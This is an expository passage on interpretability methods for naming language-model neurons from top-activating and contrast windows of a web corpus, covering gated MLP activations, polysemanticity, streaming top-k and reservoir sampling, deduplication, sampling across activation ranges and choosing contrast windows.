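# Naming neurons from natural text: top-activating and contrast windows from a web corpus

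## What a neuron is and how natural text is used to name it

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. To make each prediction, it computes a very large number of intermediate values, and interpretability is the field that tries to work out what those values represent. One of the field's older techniques is used to name a neuron, which is a single internal unit of the model. A researcher runs a large body of ordinary text through the model and collects the passages on which the neuron reaches its highest values, along with passages on which its value stays low. The researcher then names the neuron with a short phrase for whatever separates the two sets. Papers also call this name an explanation, a description or a label. They have no agreed term for the technique, but "maximum-activating dataset examples", "corpus search" and "exemplars"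 each refer to parts of it.

### From text to an activation

A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer word such as "marzipan" may break into two or three. The model turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Attention layers carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process the vector at each token separately, but their neurons can still respond to context because attention may have added information from earlier tokens. At the word "bank", for example, the vector may already include the information that the text is about rivers.

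A neuron, in what follows, means one unit of the hidden layer inside an MLP. At every token it outputs one number, its activation. In older transformers, the family of networks to which nearly all language models belong, the neuron takes a weighted sum of the vector's entries and applies a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Newer models mostly have gated MLPs, in which each neuron takes two weighted sums and multiplies them together. *Prox* (2026), a paper on activation sparsity, lists Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral among the models with the most common gated design, SwiGLU, and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) adds DeepSeek-V2 and Kimi K2. For a single SwiGLU neuron, Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, write the activation as

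$$a = \mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)$$

where *x* is the normalised vector at the token and the two *w*'s are lists of weights fixed in training. The first factor is the gate branch and the second the up branch. Swish(*z*) equals *z* divided by (1 + e^−*z*). It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged, brings large negative ones close to zero, and dips a little below zero in between. The layer then multiplies a third list of weights, the neuron's output vector, by *a* and adds the result to the residual stream.

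Suppose the gate sum is 3 and the up sum is 2. Swish(3) is about 2.86, so the activation is about 5.7. If the gate sum stays at 3 but the up sum is −2, the activation is about −5.7, and the layer subtracts the output vector instead of adding it. If the gate sum is −6, Swish gives about −0.015, and the activation stays near zero for any moderate value of the up sum.

A neuron's activation is a matter of degree, so a researcher who wants to count the neuron as "on" or "off" has to choose a threshold. A gated neuron can also have positive or negative activations, and the passages that produce strongly negative ones may be unrelated to those that produce strongly positive ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, therefore treat every gated neuron as two units, one per sign. They find that strong activations of each sign are associated with a single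 direction in the residual stream, and that the two directions are roughly perpendicular.

### Polysemantic neurons and sparse-autoencoder features

A short name presupposes that a neuron responds to one thing, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it stores them as nearly perpendicular directions that each involve many neurons, and any one neuron takes part in several. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) estimated the number of meanings per neuron. They had a language model draft every plausible reading of a neuron's highest-activation passages, split the draft into single conditions and clustered those by meaning. They found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the layer, and 2.2 to 2.5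 in the smaller Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. These counts are rough because they depend on how finely the conditions are clustered. A neuron can also seem polysemantic when it responds to only one thing. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy* (2026) points out that a neuron active on both the financial and the river sense of "bank" may simply respond to the written word, in which case the word is a good name for it.

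How mixed a neuron looks depends on which part of its activation range the passages come from. Shabalin and Piotrowski used a test that scores how distinguishable a unit's activating passages are to compare neurons of Gemma 3 4B with the learned features of a transcoder, a second network trained to imitate the MLP layer. The neurons scored about as well as the features on the very highest activations, but noticeably worse on passages sampled across the whole range. A name based on the top-ranked passages may therefore be wrong for most of the passages that activate the neuron, even if it fits the top ones.

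Sparse autoencoders are the best-known attempt to get units with one meaning each. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the model they are studying. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) describe the standard form in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. An encoder maps the model's vector at a token to a much longer list of numbers, the features, most of which are zero. A decoder then rebuilds the original vector as a weighted sum of directions, one for each active feature. Training penalises reconstruction error and total feature activation. Their largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. They presented each feature through passages from the 20 texts that activated it most, as is done for neurons. One well-known example is the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge.

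Much of the recent evidence about naming comes from such features, so it applies to neurons only by analogy, and how far it carries over is unsettled. Templeton and colleagues found that 82% of the features they checked had no neuron whose activations correlated with the feature's above 0.3. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that close to half of the transcoder features active in late layers line up with a single neuron. The two figures conflict less than they seem to, because the first counts all features of a dictionary trained on the residual stream and the second counts only active features of dictionaries trained on the MLP. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) recommends getting as much as possible from neurons before turning to learned features.

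### The procedure in five steps

Here is the whole procedure on an invented neuron, somewhere in the middle layers of an invented model.

1. **Record.** The researcher runs some millions of documents through the model and records the neuron's activation at every token.
2. **Rank.** She cuts the documents into windows, short runs of consecutive tokens, and sorts them by the highest activation inside each. The top-activating windows read "simmer until the sauce thickens", "bake until golden" and "whisk until stiff peaks form", with the peak on "until" every time.
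3. **Contrast.** Beside these she sets windows on which the neuron stays low. Windows drawn at random (a match report, a privacy policy) differ from the top ones in every respect and would allow the name "recipes". Low-activation windows from other recipes, such as ingredient lists, rule that name out. So do low-activation windows that contain the word, such as "open until nine", for the name "the word until".
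4. **Name.** She writes: "until" in an instruction, before the state that ends the step.
5. **Test.** On held-out windows, which she kept back while writing, the name makes predictions. "Knit until the piece measures ten centimetres" should activate the neuron, and "closed until Friday" should not. If the knitting window stays near zero, the name is too broad and the cooking has to go back into it.

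The researcher in this example did not set out to find "until". Oba, Yoshinaga and Toyoda (2021), in *Exploratory Model Analysis Using Data-Driven Neuron Representations*, call this approach bottom-up, meaning that the concept comes from the ranked text and the researcher needs no hypothesis beforehand. A top-down study starts from a concept and checks whether some part of the model tracks it, as a researcher also does with handwritten prompts. A bottom-up study still depends on the researcher's choice of corpus, contrast windows and wording, and it cannot turn up a concept that the corpus lacks.

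### Two questions that are easy to confuse

*Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) distinguishes "concept search", finding what a given neuron responds to, from "neuron search", finding which neurons respond to a given concept. Naming neurons from natural text is a form of concept search.

Neuron search begins with a labelled set of words. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, compared six ways of doing it, of which the simplest gives neuron *n* the score

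$$R(n, C) = \mu(C) - \mu(\hat{C})$$

the neuron's mean activation on words that belong to concept *C* (country names, say) minus its mean activation on all other words. Sorting the neurons by *R* yields a ranking for country names. But the score averages over everything outside the concept, so a neuron can come first for country names and still respond more strongly to airports. The other methods in the comparison include classifiers that predict the concept from activations, and these have a trap of their own. When Fan and colleagues gave a classifier 30 randomly chosen units of BERT, an early transformer, it still predicted parts of speech with an accuracy of 0.81, against 0.95 for the 30 units from the best selection method.

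Shabalin and Piotrowski's results show that a neuron can distinguish a phrase from other text without the phrase being a good name for it. They took 1,500 two-word phrases from web text and looked for neurons whose activations separate each phrase from other text. The neurons they selected had an average AUC of 0.988, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. They then checked the single window on which each selected unit was most active. For transcoder features, that window contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases, but for neurons the figure was close to zero.

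### Before language models wrote the names

Computer vision researchers were the first to rank inputs by one unit's activation. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013) uses almost the same method as today. It computes one unit's activation on about 10 million image regions, sorts them by activation, removes near-duplicates and displays the top ones. It doesn't average the regions, because an average would hide that a unit responds to two kinds of picture.

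Work on text began with researchers inspecting activations by eye. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) trained recurrent networks on *War and Peace* and the source code of the Linux kernel. These networks read text one character at a time and carry a memory forward. The researchers coloured running text by the value of a single memory cell. One cell started high on each new line and declined until the line ended. Others switched on inside quotation marks or comments, or activated more strongly with deeper indentation. Some cells kept track of quotations over about 230 characters, although training passed error signals back over only 100. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this early work as largely manual. The work also focused on cells that happened to be legible, so it provides little information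 about the rest. Soon afterwards, researchers began ranking text by how strongly it activated a unit. Sajjad and colleagues credit Kádár and colleagues (2017) with extracting the 20 five-word contexts that most activated each unit and identifying the concept by eye.

A year later, *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) tested whether searching a corpus finds what a neuron responds to, by comparing strings from the corpus with constructed ones. The construction method treats each position in a short string as a mixture of all the words in the vocabulary, adjusts the mixtures step by step to raise the neuron's activation, and gradually forces each mixture to settle on one word. On a small network trained on 566,435 image captions, the constructed strings reached clearly higher activations than the best strings from the corpus.

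Poerner and colleagues' best-known case is a unit in the network's output layer (so not an MLP neuron) whose activation is the score for "race" as the next word. The top corpus string, "finish line at a horse", had an activation of 9.45 and suggests horse racing. The constructed string, "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they", reached 13.32 and also suggests motorbikes. They had predicted this kind of failure because a corpus search covers only existing text, so if two subjects seldom occur together, the best match may show only one of them. The comparison is a little unfair to corpus search because it uses only the best string from each method, and the top fifty corpus strings might well have included a motorbike. The concern still applies, though, and it comes up again whenever researchers change the corpus and a neuron's subject seems to change too. Constructed strings are also barely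 readable and unlike anything the model processes in normal use.

Oba and colleagues made that complaint about constructed strings in 2021 and returned to human-written text on a much larger scale. They ran 82 million sentences from books, Wikipedia, social media, reviews and news through BERT and kept the 10,000 highest-scoring sentences for each "neuron". Their "neuron" was one of the 768 numbers in the output of each of BERT's 12 layers, averaged over the sentence, so again not an MLP neuron. Collecting the sentences took about ten hours on eight GPUs. In a separate run on Wikipedia, the lists were 96% settled after 2 million sentences, although lists for units with a very specific subject kept gaining new entries. The researchers used software to search each list for frequent word patterns, parts of speech and sources, then wrote the names by hand. Chance is unlikely to explain the result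 for their "Social Media neuron", where 82.2% of the sentences came from a set of tweets that made up about 2% of the corpus.

Other names from that study are less well supported. The top sentences of the "Noun neuron" are 91.7% nouns, but they average 3.8 words, against 18.9 in the corpus. Those of the "Short sentence neuron" average 3.5 words and are 67.5% nouns, so from these figures alone one could nearly swap the two names. All eight units that Oba and colleagues present have top sentences shorter than the corpus average. Averaging over tokens probably contributes to this, because a mean over four tokens varies more than a mean over twenty, so short sentences will often rank near the top whatever the unit responds to.

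In 2023 OpenAI used a language model to write the names of neurons, which had been the last manual step, and most later work has done the same. Liu and colleagues observe that the automated methods still mostly give each neuron a single description, even if it responds to several things.

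## Recording activations over a corpus and ranking the windows

Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 neurons in all. Running 512 million tokens of text through it produces about 235 trillion activations, which would take up 470 terabytes at two bytes each. Naming the neurons requires very little of this data, so a researcher streams the corpus through the model once and keeps three things for each neuron: the windows with the highest activations so far, a random sample of other windows, and a tally of how often each level of activation occurred.

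### One pass through the corpus

The program feeds text to the model in segments of a few hundred tokens. It then cuts each segment into the shorter windows that it ranks. In outline:

```
for document in shuffled_corpus:
    for segment in cut(document, 256 tokens):
        a = run_model(start_token + segment)   # a[neuron, position]
        discard the start token's activations
        for window in cut(segment, 32 tokens):
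            offer window to shared_sample
            for neuron in neurons:
                for sign in (+1, -1):
                    score, peak = maximum of sign * a[neuron, t], t in window
                    band = band_of(neuron, sign, score)
                    tally[neuron, sign, band] += 1
                    offer (score, document, peak) to sample[neuron, sign, band]
                    offer (score, document, peak) to top[neuron, sign]
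```

Each `top` list is a heap that keeps its lowest entry first, so the program can reject almost all windows with a single comparison. If the corpus is in random order, the *i*-th window enters a list of length *k* with probability *k*/*i*, which gives roughly *k*(1 + ln(*N*/*k*)) insertions over *N* windows. With *k* = 32 and *N* = 4 million, that is about 400 insertions per neuron.

Each `sample` is a reservoir, which draws a fair random sample from a stream of unknown length. It accepts the first *r* windows. After that, the *i*-th arrival replaces a randomly chosen entry with probability *r*/*i*. An entry survives the next arrival with probability *i*/(*i*+1), so the chance that any given window is still there at the end is

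$$\frac{r}{i}\cdot\frac{i}{i+1}\cdot\frac{i+1}{i+2}\cdots\frac{N-1}{N}=\frac{r}{N}$$

whatever its place in the stream. The `shared_sample` is one more reservoir, common to all neurons, and it supplies the random contrast. The other reservoirs each cover one band of one neuron's activation range, and their use will become clear once the top lists turn out to be insufficient. The program needs the boundaries of the bands before it starts, so a short trial run over a million tokens or so has to find each neuron's usual range. The top band should have no upper limit.

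The lists store each window's address (document and position) instead of its text, which the program can look up afterwards. At 12 bytes per entry, lists of 32 windows for both signs of every Llama-3-8B neuron take about 350 megabytes. Twenty bands, with ten windows in each, add a little over 2 gigabytes. Real code would also replace the inner loops with operations on a whole layer at a time, appending each batch's scores to the table of top scores and keeping the *k* largest in each row.

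In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) could store more because they worked with transcoder features, most of which are zero at any given token. They saved the sparse activations for 24 million tokens in roughly five hours on one A100 GPU, using about 12 gigabytes per layer. Neurons in a gated MLP are almost never exactly zero, so saving only their nonzero activations wouldn't reduce storage in the same way.

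### Where to read the neuron, and at which tokens

The program has to record a gated neuron's activation after its two branches are multiplied, at the input to the layer's last weight matrix. Recording only the gate branch is an easy mistake, because the software applies the activation function there. A neuron with an activation of −5.7 could then get a score of 2.86, and windows of opposite sign would end up in one list. Ranking the correct activations by absolute value would also mix the signs, so the program keeps a separate list for each sign.

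Many models are trained with a special beginning-of-sequence token at the start of every text. The program should put this token in front of each segment and ignore the activations at it. The first position has no earlier text, and transformers often have extreme values there whatever the input. If the ranking included those values, the same token would fill the top list of many neurons. Leaving the token out doesn't help, because the first word of the segment then takes the first position. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, began each of their 256-token segments with this token. When they named autoencoder features for Gemma models, they discarded the activations at the token because those autoencoders weren't trained on them.

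A few units respond to position in the segment. In July 2024, EleutherAI described a filter for these that counts how often each sparse-autoencoder feature is active at every position and flags those whose activity depends strongly on position. In GPT-2, fewer than 0.1% of the features in any layer were positional, with more of them in the early layers. The check needs only one extra tally per position, and without it a positional unit could get a name based on whatever texts tend to start with.

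EleutherAI also looked for features that respond to a single word regardless of context. It selected features with at most 20 distinct tokens among the top 80% of their activations, then placed each of those tokens among 19 random ones and checked whether the feature still activated. A substantial share of the features in GPT-2's early layers passed this test. The tokens themselves are enough to name neurons of this kind, so the researcher can spend her reading time on the others.

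### How long a window should be

The segment length determines how much context the model has, and the window is the part of the segment shown to the reader. If segments are too short, a unit can fail to activate at all. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the features in a 131,000-feature autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B never activated in 10 million tokens of 256-token segments. With 1,024-token segments, the length used to train the autoencoder, only 5% never activated. Changing the corpus had an even larger effect. On text closer to the training data, only 1% never activated with 256-token segments. A neuron with an unimpressive top list may therefore respond strongly only to longer passages, or to a kind of text that the corpus lacks.

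Paulo and colleagues compared windows of 16, 32 and 64 tokens. They scored the resulting names by detection, in which a language model given only the name must pick out the passages that activate the feature. The median scores were 0.74, 0.74 and 0.70, where a random name gets about 0.5. Length made little difference on average, and longer windows were if anything slightly worse. But the researchers expected their 32-token windows to work badly for features that depend on longer passages, and a median over all features is a poor measure of how window length affects such a minority.

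Which side of the peak the window covers matters more. In Llama and similar models, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so nothing after the peak can have influenced the activation there. The text before the peak is the evidence for what triggered the neuron, while the text after it hints at what the neuron might help the model predict. A window cut on a fixed grid may have its peak on the first token and so omit all the preceding text. Since the program has stored the position of the peak, it can cut the window again for display and put, say, three quarters of it before the peak. Keeping the peak in the same place in every window is fine for reading, but it reveals where the peak is if the windows later serve as test items.

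### Maximum or mean

The outline scores a window by its highest activation. Using the mean instead can produce a very different ranking. For example, one 32-token window might have an activation of 9 on one token and zero on the rest, while another has 0.5 on every token. The first window ranks far higher by maximum but lower by mean, with 0.28 against 0.5.

For a neuron that responds to a particular word or phrase, the maximum is the better choice because the mean dilutes a single sharp peak. However, a single anomalous token is enough to put a window at the top of a list ranked by the maximum. The mean suits neurons that stay moderately active through a whole passage, for example one in a certain language or tone. But unless all windows have the same number of tokens, the mean brings back the length effect that probably distorted some of the names in Oba, Yoshinaga and Toyoda's study of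 BERT. A researcher who suspects that a neuron tracks something diffuse can keep a second list ranked by the mean with little extra work.

### Repeated text

Identical text produces identical activations. If the corpus contains ten thousand copies of the same cookie notice or software licence, and one phrase in it strongly activates a neuron, the copies all rank equally at the top and fill the list. The 32 windows then amount to a single observation, and the researcher might mistakenly name the neuron after the subject of that text.

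Golimblevskaia and colleagues filtered their corpus before recording activations. They split it into sentences, dropped the shortest 5% and the longest 5%, and removed duplicates and sentences that consisted only of numbers or symbols. A neuron that responds most to section headings or rows of figures may then be named for a weaker trigger, because the filtering removed its strongest examples. Splitting the text into sentences also removes any context that an earlier sentence would have supplied.

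It is safer to leave the corpus as it is and filter out duplicates when adding windows to the list. The program can compute a short fingerprint of the 16 tokens that end at the peak and reject any window whose fingerprint is already in the list. Near-copies that differ by a date or a name need a looser comparison, such as the share of three-token sequences that two windows have in common. The tally should still count every copy, because the neuron was active on all of them. Otherwise the base rate, the share of all windows on which the neuron is active above some threshold, would be too low.

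A long document can fill a top list in the same way. A biography of Napoleon might supply all 32 windows for a neuron, and a reader couldn't tell whether the neuron responds to French generals, biographies, or the name "Bonaparte". Capping each top list at one window per document prevents this. If a document already has an entry, a new window from that document replaces it only if the new window ranks higher. The cap also means that no segment should cross a document boundary, since the model could otherwise carry information from one document into the other.

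### The scale of real runs

A public data set of snippets for Llama-3-8B's neurons was built by running 4 million random 128-token segments from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, through the model. The run took about 12 hours on one A100. The data set contains the 32 snippets with the highest activation for each of the 458,752 neurons, for a total of more than 14 million snippets of 64 tokens each.

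To save memory, they made only one token per segment eligible for a neuron's list, the one with 96 tokens before it. This also gives every candidate plenty of context, keeps a segment from appearing twice in a list and excludes the first position. But it discards most of the activations the model computed. For a neuron that reacts strongly to one token in a million, only about 4 such tokens would have been eligible, and the other 28 places in its list would have gone to the next-highest activations. If all of the last 64 tokens in each segment had been eligible, there would have been about 256. The snippets also show only 32 of the 96 tokens before the peak, so readers can't see a trigger 50 tokens back.

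The compilers report neurons in the lower layers that respond to a single word or part of a word. In higher layers, they found one that responds to something being removed or relieved to improve a bad situation (layer 15) and one that responds to highly intelligent and successful people (layer 24). They chose these examples by reading lists of top-activating windows, without using contrast windows or tests.

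Some runs for learned features have used far less text, and others far more. MaxAct\*, a naming method that Golimblevskaia and colleagues used as a baseline, keeps the top 1,000 activations for each feature, draws 15 at random, and gives them to the language model that writes the name.

| Run | Unit | Tokens run through the model | Window | What the namer reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B snippets | neurons | 512 million | 64 tokens | the top 32 |
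| Paulo and colleagues | sparse-autoencoder features | 10 million | 32 tokens | 40, from various parts of the range |
| Golimblevskaia and colleagues | transcoder features | 24 million | one sentence | 100, from the whole range |
| MaxAct\* baseline | transcoder features | 2.3 billion | one sentence | 15, drawn from the top 1,000 |

Ten million tokens are enough for common units but not for rare ones. In the run by Paulo and colleagues, about 10% of the features in the 16,000-feature autoencoder and 30% of those in the 131,000-feature one were active at most 200 times, so a "top 200" for these features includes every activation.

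### What the top of the ranking leaves out

The 32 best of 4 million candidates are the top 0.0008%. If a neuron is active on 1% of tokens, 40,000 of the candidates activated it, and the list includes fewer than one in a thousand of them. A larger corpus makes a list of the same length more extreme, not more representative. The random draw in MaxAct\* is spread over 1,000 places, so a few unusual windows are less likely to determine the name, but 1,000 activations are still a very small fraction of 2.3 billion tokens.

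The clearest demonstrations that the rest of the range can be different come from vision models, where a "neuron" usually means a channel, which applies the same filter all over an image and outputs a grid of activations. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) averaged each grid to get one number per image, divided the range between zero and a neuron's maximum into eight equal bands, and plotted which classes of image fell into each. Neuron 136, in a late layer of the image classifier ResNet-50, responds to snow and skiing at the top of its range, but lower down the images are mostly of dogs and similar animals. Existing naming methods missed the dogs because they used only the top of the range. Neuron 140 varies less, responding to birds throughout its range but to different kinds of bird at different levels.

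Oikarinen and Weng also asked whether the lower activations matter to the network. They set one neuron at a time to zero, ran the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet and measured, for each image, how much the classifier's accuracy and loss changed. The share of a neuron's total effect that came from its most activating images was, on average over all layers:

| Most activating images | Share of the neuron's total effect |
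|---|---|
| top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% |
| top 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% |
| top 2% | 10.2% |
| top 10% | 31.4% |
| top 50% | 77.5% |

An image in the top 0.2% has more than seven times the effect of an average one, but these images still account for only a small part of what the neuron does. The effect is more concentrated in the last group of layers, where the top 10% of images account for 39% of it, than in the first layer, where they account for 12%. However, the measure adds up absolute changes, so many tiny shifts can outweigh a few large ones, even though a neuron's name doesn't need to cover every tiny shift.

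The same two researchers had noticed the problem earlier. In *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), they named vision neurons from their top images and then looked at random images from further down the ranking. Images from the top 0.1% mostly fitted the name. Those from the top 1% and 5% often showed quite different things that were only slightly related to it, although names for colours held up better than names for objects. Part of this drift, as Oikarinen and Weng also explain, occurs because each class has few images. ImageNet's validation set has 50 per class, exactly 0.1% of the total, so even a perfect detector for one class would have only images of other classes below that point. The cut-off should therefore depend on how common the concept is, rather than being a fixed percentage.

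These results may not carry over fully to text, partly because the image studies average activations over each image. A small dog in the corner of a photograph can produce a strong local activation and still leave the image with a low mean, so "lower activation" in these studies may sometimes mean "smaller object". Text windows scored by their maximum don't have that ambiguity. But there is also direct evidence from language models. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that Gemma neurons are much less coherent across their whole activation range than at the very top.

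### The chance of missing a meaning

Suppose a neuron has two unrelated meanings and the second makes up 5% of the windows above some cut-off. The chance that *n* independent draws from above the cut-off all miss it is

$$P(\text{missed}) = 0.95^{\,n}$$

This chance is 46% for MaxAct\*'s 15 draws, about 36% for 20, about 13% for 40 and about 0.6% for 100. It falls below 5% at 59 draws.

Even these figures are optimistic, because a single odd window among 20 looks like noise. If a reader needs to see three examples before she recognises a second meaning, 20 draws give her a 7.5% chance of getting them, while 100 draws give her about 88%. The calculation also assumes independent draws. Copies of the same text, or many windows from one document, reduce the effective number of draws.

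Drawing more windows from above the cut-off doesn't help if the second meaning's activations all fall below it. Suppose the neuron that responds to "until" in recipes has 40,000 recipe windows with peaks between 5 and 9, and a second meaning whose peaks never exceed 4. No draw from above a cut-off of 5 would find the second meaning, and a strict top list would have to include all 40,000 recipe windows before reaching the first example of it. Neuron 136 has this problem, so a longer list of snow scenes would not have helped much.

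Golimblevskaia and colleagues report that when a transcoder feature has one dominant meaning and some minor ones, methods that read the top examples almost always recover only the dominant one. Which meaning dominates among the top examples depends partly on the corpus, because some kinds of text that produce high activations are much more common in it than others.

### Sampling across the activation range

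The remedy is to draw windows from every part of the range, which is the purpose of the banded reservoirs in the outline. The bands can be deciles or intervals of equal width. Each decile holds the same number of activating windows. Since most activations are weak, nearly all of the deciles lie close to the bottom of the range, and the sample resembles a random draw from all activating windows. Bands of equal width, like the eight in Oikarinen and Weng's plots, cover strong activations as fully as weak ones, though the highest bands may contain only a few windows.

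Golimblevskaia and colleagues chose something in between. They sort activations into 20 bins, give each activation in a bin of size *n* the weight 1/*n*^0.9, and draw 100 without replacement. A bin's total weight is then *n* × 1/*n*^0.9 = *n*^0.1, so a bin with a million activations has only about 2.5 times the total weight of a bin with a hundred. They call the bins quantiles, but true quantiles would all be the same size, and every activation would get the same weight. Anyone who rebuilds the method should therefore cut the bins by activation value.

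Paulo and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of sampling schemes, on sparse-autoencoder features of Gemma 2 9B. A language model wrote names from the top examples, from a random draw over all activating examples, or from a draw stratified by activation quantile. They tested every name on 100 activating passages, ten from each decile of activation, and 100 non-activating ones. They used detection and fuzzing, in which the judge says whether the right tokens are marked. They also used a score that takes less compute, based on the similarity between text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning).

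| Examples shown to the namer | Detection (median) | Fuzzing (median) | Embedding (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| top | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| random | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| by quantile | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

The differences are small compared with the spread between features, where the middle half of the fuzzing scores for top examples runs from 0.64 to 0.83. On the embedding score, the order is reversed. Names from top examples were too narrow: they were better at rejecting passages that don't activate the feature, but failed more often on passages that activate it weakly. Random and quantile sampling gave almost the same results, which makes sense if sampling from equal-sized quantiles is just a more evenly spread random sample.

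The medians don't show that the better source of examples varied by feature. For one feature, the top examples led to a name about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect, in chemistry, computing and so on. The random examples also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, so the feature apparently responds to a string of letters. The broader name from the random examples scored 0.93 on detection, compared with 0.74 for the name about buffers. For another feature, the top examples led to the better name. They were about food and leftovers, and the name based on them scored 0.89. The random examples led to a vague description of prepositions, articles and words of quantity, which scored 0.54, close to guessing.

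How much this comparison matters depends on what the name is for. The test sampled every decile equally, so it favoured names written from a similar mix of examples, and EleutherAI said the same of its own earlier experiments. Those experiments compared names written from the top 10, 20 or 40 examples with names written from three other sets: draws from the top 200, draws from all activating examples, and a half-and-half mixture. For GPT-2 features, names from the top alone again did worse than names from the whole range. A test on top examples only would probably have favoured the narrow names, and Paulo and colleagues point out that it would have hidden the problem. A researcher who wants to know what a feature's strongest activations mean has good reason to prefer the narrow name, as long as she states the range it covers.

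The comparison in *Circuit Insights* doesn't settle the matter either, because it can't separate the effect of corpus size from that of the sampling scheme. The best descriptions came from sampling the top activations in a 2.3-billion-token corpus, while the full-range samples came from a 24-million-token corpus. Golimblevskaia and colleagues nonetheless conclude that sampling the full distribution gives a more faithful picture.

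There is also a serious argument for reading only windows near the top of the ranking. EleutherAI observed that a feature's weak activations tend to be less related to what it represents. Golimblevskaia and colleagues think that reading only the top examples makes particular sense for MLP neurons, whose activations are noisier than those of learned features. A sparse-autoencoder feature is zero on most tokens, so any positive value means it is active. But a gated neuron is slightly above or below zero on nearly every token, so a researcher who takes deciles over all its activations will spend most of her reading on text that the neuron hardly responds to.

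For neurons she therefore has to set a floor herself. The tally shows where the bulk of near-zero values ends and the tail begins, and gives the base rate for any floor she tries. Alternatively, she can count a neuron as active only at tokens where it is among the *k* most active in its layer. Paulo and colleagues found that this made neurons easier to name, though the neurons still scored well below sparse-autoencoder features.

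A reasonable default is to divide the activations above the floor into equal-width bands, take a few windows from each, and show the reader which band each window comes from. Seeing snow scenes and dogs shuffled together can lead the reader to a vague name such as "outdoor scenes", but sorting the same images by activation shows two separate meanings. According to Oikarinen and Weng, Rosa and colleagues (2023) wrote a separate description for each of five activation ranges, but the resulting 15 concepts per neuron were hard to take in. It is often enough to write one name for the upper bands, check it against the lower ones, and add a second name only where the first clearly stops fitting.

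## Choosing the contrast windows

Contrast windows show how common a property is in other text. Without that comparison, a property shared by windows from any part of the activation range means little. For example, if 45 of 50 top-activating windows contain the word "the", but so do 44 of 50 windows picked at random, the word is little evidence of what the neuron responds to.

Contrast windows can show that a name is too broad, but not that it is too narrow. EleutherAI gives the example of a sparse-autoencoder feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Windows where "stop" appears in other contexts and the feature doesn't activate show that the name "the word stop" is too broad. The name "stop after don't" is too narrow, since it leaves out "stop" after "won't". Low-activation windows can't reveal this because the missing cases all activate the feature. The researcher has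 to read more of the activating windows to find the missing cases.

### Random windows

The random sample from the recording pass is the easiest contrast to get. It rules out properties that most text has, such as being in English or containing common words, but it can't separate properties that usually occur together. Recipes tend to have imperative verbs, quantities, numbered steps and food names, while random web text rarely has any of these, so each of them looks like a good name for a neuron whose top windows are recipes.

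Some random windows will also activate the neuron. This hardly matters for sparse-autoencoder features, because Paulo and colleagues put the share of relevant contexts that activate each feature at less than 0.01%. At that rate, only about one in 200 contrast sets of 50 windows would contain an activating window. But if a neuron has a base rate of 10%, about five of 50 random windows activate it. Those five probably share whatever the top windows have in common, so the two sets look more alike than they should. The researcher can avoid this by checking the recorded activations and keeping only random windows where they are low. She still needs the unfiltered sample to estimate how common a property is in the corpus.

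Some contrasts are even easier than random text. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025), a language model writes neutral sentences for testing a description, using a prompt that requires a "completely unrelated topic" and no tokens related to the feature. A description that gets only the topic right would do well against such sentences.

### Windows matched on length, token or genre

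In a matched contrast, the low-activation windows share a chosen property with the top-activating ones. If the property is equally common in both sets, it can't explain why the neuron is active on one and not the other. Length is the simplest property to match. A longer window has more chances to contain a high activation, so all windows should have the same number of tokens.

To match on the token, the researcher takes the peak token of each top window and searches the corpus for another place where it occurs but the neuron's activation stays low. If the token is common and the search finds no such place, the neuron responds to the token whatever the context, and the token serves as its name. If the search finds many, something in the preceding text must matter as well. The calibrated concept profile, a procedure for hand-picked prompts, includes a comparable set of prompts in which the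 token appears out of its role.

Matching on genre requires a genre label for every window, which can come from the web address or a language model. An alternative that needs no labels is to take a low-activation window from the same document as each top window. The two windows will usually share the same genre, subject, author and formatting.

If both sets are matched on a property, such as being recipes, the comparison shows that the property isn't enough to activate the neuron, but not whether it is necessary. Matching can also remove the difference the neuron responds to. If a neuron is active throughout any French text, the only low-activation windows in the same document might be page numbers and email addresses, and the resulting name could be "ordinary prose". A matched contrast should therefore be used in addition to the random one, not instead of it.

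### Near misses and the top windows of other neurons

Researchers can find near misses by text similarity without first having to think of a property to match on. They compute a text embedding for every window and search for the low-activation windows closest to each top one. *Automated Interpretability*, the documentation of the Delphi library that Paulo and colleagues released, describes a search of this kind and calls the results hard negatives, meaning non-activating examples that are easy to mistake for activating ones.

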